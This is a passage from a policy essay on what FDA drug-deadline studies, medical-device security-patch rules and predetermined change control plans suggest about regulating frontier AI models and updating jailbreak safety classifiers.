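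The FDA found mistakes in Carpenter's data. He admitted omitting "four or five" black-box warnings but said the agency's own records had missed many too, and he published his raw data. In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before deadlines (about 13) had serious problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others (about 11), according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The link remained after the correction, but with so few cases, the odds of serious problems could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 8 times higher for the near-deadline drugs.

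Four years later, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, showed how strongly the deadlines shaped the timing of approvals. The FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a priority drug still under review in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had dropped almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. The team also repeated the safety comparison on a slightly longer run of drugs, but these overlapped with the drugs in the first study, so this was not an independent test.

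*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, also found more problems after near-deadline approvals. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, by Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), looked at an informal deadline, the end of the year. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators gave almost 19% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months.

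| Study | Drugs | Comparison | Later problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, corrected | 314, approved 1993–2005 | Two months before a deadline against other times | 15% against 5% |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337, approved 1993–2007 | Same | Odds of a black-box warning 3.3 times as high, and of a safety withdrawal 6.9 times |
| *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* | 222, approved 2001–2010 | Near a deadline against other times | 1.9 times the rate of safety events |
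| Cohen and colleagues | American and European approvals | December against other months | About 20% more reported adverse effects |

### Rushed reviews or harder drugs

Reviewers may need all the available time for the most difficult drugs, in which case riskier drugs would tend to be approved near the deadline even if nobody rushed. The *JAMA* study gives some support to this explanation. Drugs approved in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events, probably because the easiest cases got the quickest reviews. This result also counts against the idea that a fast review is dangerous in itself.

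Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for the disease, the drug's priority status and how many earlier drugs treated the same condition. The December study has a further advantage because the time of year has no obvious connection with how dangerous a drug is. Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others. They also found no sign that companies had timed risky applications to fall due in December.

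Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about whether reviewers could have done better. They found that most of the easily measured information available during a review did not predict later safety problems, which might therefore not have been avoidable. One co-author, Clark Nardinelli, was the FDA economist who had responded to the 2008 study. Their result still suggests that extra review time helps only if reviewers can learn something useful in it.

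If rushing is the cause, the damage probably happens late in the review. Carpenter and colleagues used records of the FDA's advisory committees to argue that deadlines compress the final discussions, when staff settle the label and decide how to warn doctors. A hurried reviewer may approve the right drug at the wrong dose or overlook a dangerous combination. Officials reviewing a frontier model could similarly make poor decisions about who gets access and with which safeguards at the end of an otherwise careful review.

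This evidence does not establish that drug deadlines do more harm than good. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed December approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. If a regulator is too cautious the rest of the year, its December decisions might even be better. Cohen and colleagues suggest holding drugs from the year-end rush for one more check in January, which would keep most of the speed gained from deadlines.

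Time pressure would affect American reviews of frontier models differently from drug reviews, because a developer can release its model when the 30-day limit runs out, even if the testers haven't finished. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so a reviewer who is short of time has to choose between a late decision and a hasty one. A short limit on AI reviews could instead lead to a hasty decision or none at all.

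### Security patches for medical devices

The FDA also generally requires manufacturers to apply again for approval before making a change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Many in the industry thought this requirement covered security patches, and some manufacturers told hospitals that they could not fix a known software flaw without applying again.

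The FDA has said since at least 2005 that security patches for medical devices usually do not need advance review. It repeated the point in *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), and a later FDA fact sheet lists the belief that they do need it as a common myth. A change that only strengthens security normally needs no new application, but the manufacturer must still test it and keep records.

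The 2016 guidance also gave manufacturers a reason to fix flaws quickly. If a flaw leaves patients at unacceptable risk, the company can avoid a formal report to the FDA by telling customers within 30 days and distributing a fix within 60. This applies only if nobody has been seriously harmed and the company belongs to a group that shares information about such flaws. The 60-day limit is close to a published fix time, which neither Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks nor the June order against Fable 5 contained.

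The FDA had to keep correcting the belief that these patches needed its approval, which suggests that an approval rule can discourage fixes it does not cover. It is harder to say how much delay the belief caused, because a manufacturer that did not want to pay for a patch could blame the regulator, and hospitals had their own reasons to be wary of changing equipment that worked. Anthropic's June promise to share new safeguards with government testers could cause similar confusion, since it left open whether deployment had to wait for the results.

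Some patches deserve review before release because they can cause harm themselves. In August 2017 the FDA approved new software for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, a year after an investment firm publicised security flaws in them. Based on past experience, about 0.003% of updates were expected to disable a pacemaker completely, or 14 devices if every patient had the update. No patient was known to have been harmed by hacking. A bad update to a hosted classifier is much easier to reverse, so a rule that made sense for pacemakers might be too slow for classifiers.

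### Changes approved in advance

AI devices raised a harder problem because retraining can alter how well a device diagnoses patients, so it often needs approval. In 2019 the FDA proposed a way to approve such changes in advance. Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details.

The manufacturer submits a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the company will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. The FDA must be satisfied with the device and with every listed change. When the manufacturer later retrains the device, it follows the plan's method and compares the results with criteria set in advance. If the new version meets them, the company records the change, updates the label and releases the new version without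 asking the FDA again.

If the new version fails, or the plan doesn't cover that kind of change, the manufacturer will probably need a new application. A manufacturer that releases the change anyway risks an injunction or the seizure of its devices. Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that the plan should contain only a "limited number" of modifications, each specific enough to verify. The FDA's 2025 edition of the guidance keeps the same three parts.

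Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan, and more than half of those 28 were in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The final guidance came out only that December, so the share may have risen since. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices in all, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, and most of them predate the guidance.

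*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a manufacturer that actually used its plan for changes. Its program, Fibresolve, reads chest scans to help doctors recognise a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024 along with the plan. The manufacturer, which employs some of the researchers, then added a second AI model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

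The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The old version identified 41.0% of those 83 and the new one 44.6%, or three more patients. The new version also correctly cleared 88.0% of the patients without the disease, up from 86.6%. Neither improvement was statistically significant, but the plan required only that the new version not be clearly worse. With 95% confidence, its detection rate was at most 1.2 percentage points lower than the old version's, and the plan allowed a drop of up to 10.

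With an allowance of 10 points, small losses could add up over several updates if a company compared each version only with the last. Fibresolve's plan guards against this by also requiring every update to meet the original device's pass marks.

The same structure could work for a safety classifier. The right-hand column below is hypothetical.

| Part of the plan | Fibresolve | A classifier that blocks help with hacking |
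|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Add patient data and a second model | Retrain on newly reported jailbreaks |
| Test | Both versions on the same 300 patients | Both versions on altered jailbreaks kept out of training, older attacks and harmless coding requests |
| Pass mark | Original targets, and no more than 10 points worse than the old version | A minimum share of attacks caught and a maximum share of harmless requests blocked |
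| Protection if something goes wrong | The old version takes over when patient data are missing | The developer restores the old classifier |

With such a plan, the developer could deploy each repair as soon as it passed testing, instead of waiting 30 days for approval as in the earlier hypothetical. The developer would still need time to test each repair.

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' professional society SAGES, warns that approval rules could delay useful improvements to AI devices unless plans of this kind exist. The Fibresolve study doesn't test this prediction, because Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues do not report how long the update took or how long a new application would have taken. Their paper came out more than a year and a half after the end of 2024, so one cannot assume that advance approval made the update fast.

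### Where AI models differ

A drug or device has a stated use, so it is possible to agree on a test. Fibresolve has to distinguish one disease from others, and two percentages summarise most of its performance. A frontier model answers questions about almost anything, and retraining it to refuse one kind of request can change its behaviour elsewhere, as OpenAI's uneven scores on self-harm and sexual content showed. Advance approval therefore suits a narrow classifier much better than the main model, because a short plan could not list all the possible side effects of changing the main model.

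Lung disease also does not adapt to evade a test, so the 300 patients who were a fair test of Fibresolve's first version were still a reasonable test of its second. A fixed collection of jailbreaks would go out of date much sooner because attackers adapt. Pass marks that included examples would also help attackers see what the classifier looks for. Security patches for medical devices are the closer comparison, because their makers face adaptive opponents too. The FDA mostly lets manufacturers fix security flaws first and keep the evidence for later.

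The drug studies needed many years of approvals, and more years for problems to appear. Fable 5.2 came out only five months after Fable 5, and most developers would stop selling a model before researchers could gather a comparable record of harm. Rapid replacement would also create work for the regulator, because a change plan applies to a particular device. A developer that released several models a year would need a new plan for each one unless officials let the old plan carry over.

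There is also no agreed count of AI harm to put in such a record. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected drug reactions to central databases, and anyone can count black-box warnings. Even these measures have faults, because popular drugs attract more reports and a withdrawal partly reflects how cautious the regulator is. The problem is worse for AI. A researcher who applied the 2008 method would have to count Fable 5 as a safety withdrawal, although the published evidence suggests its flaw gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

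Mistakes made at approval are also harder to correct in drugs than in hosted AI models. A company cannot change a pill's chemistry after selling it and can only revise the label or withdraw the product. Careful review before sale is therefore more valuable for drugs, though open-weight models are more like drugs in this respect.
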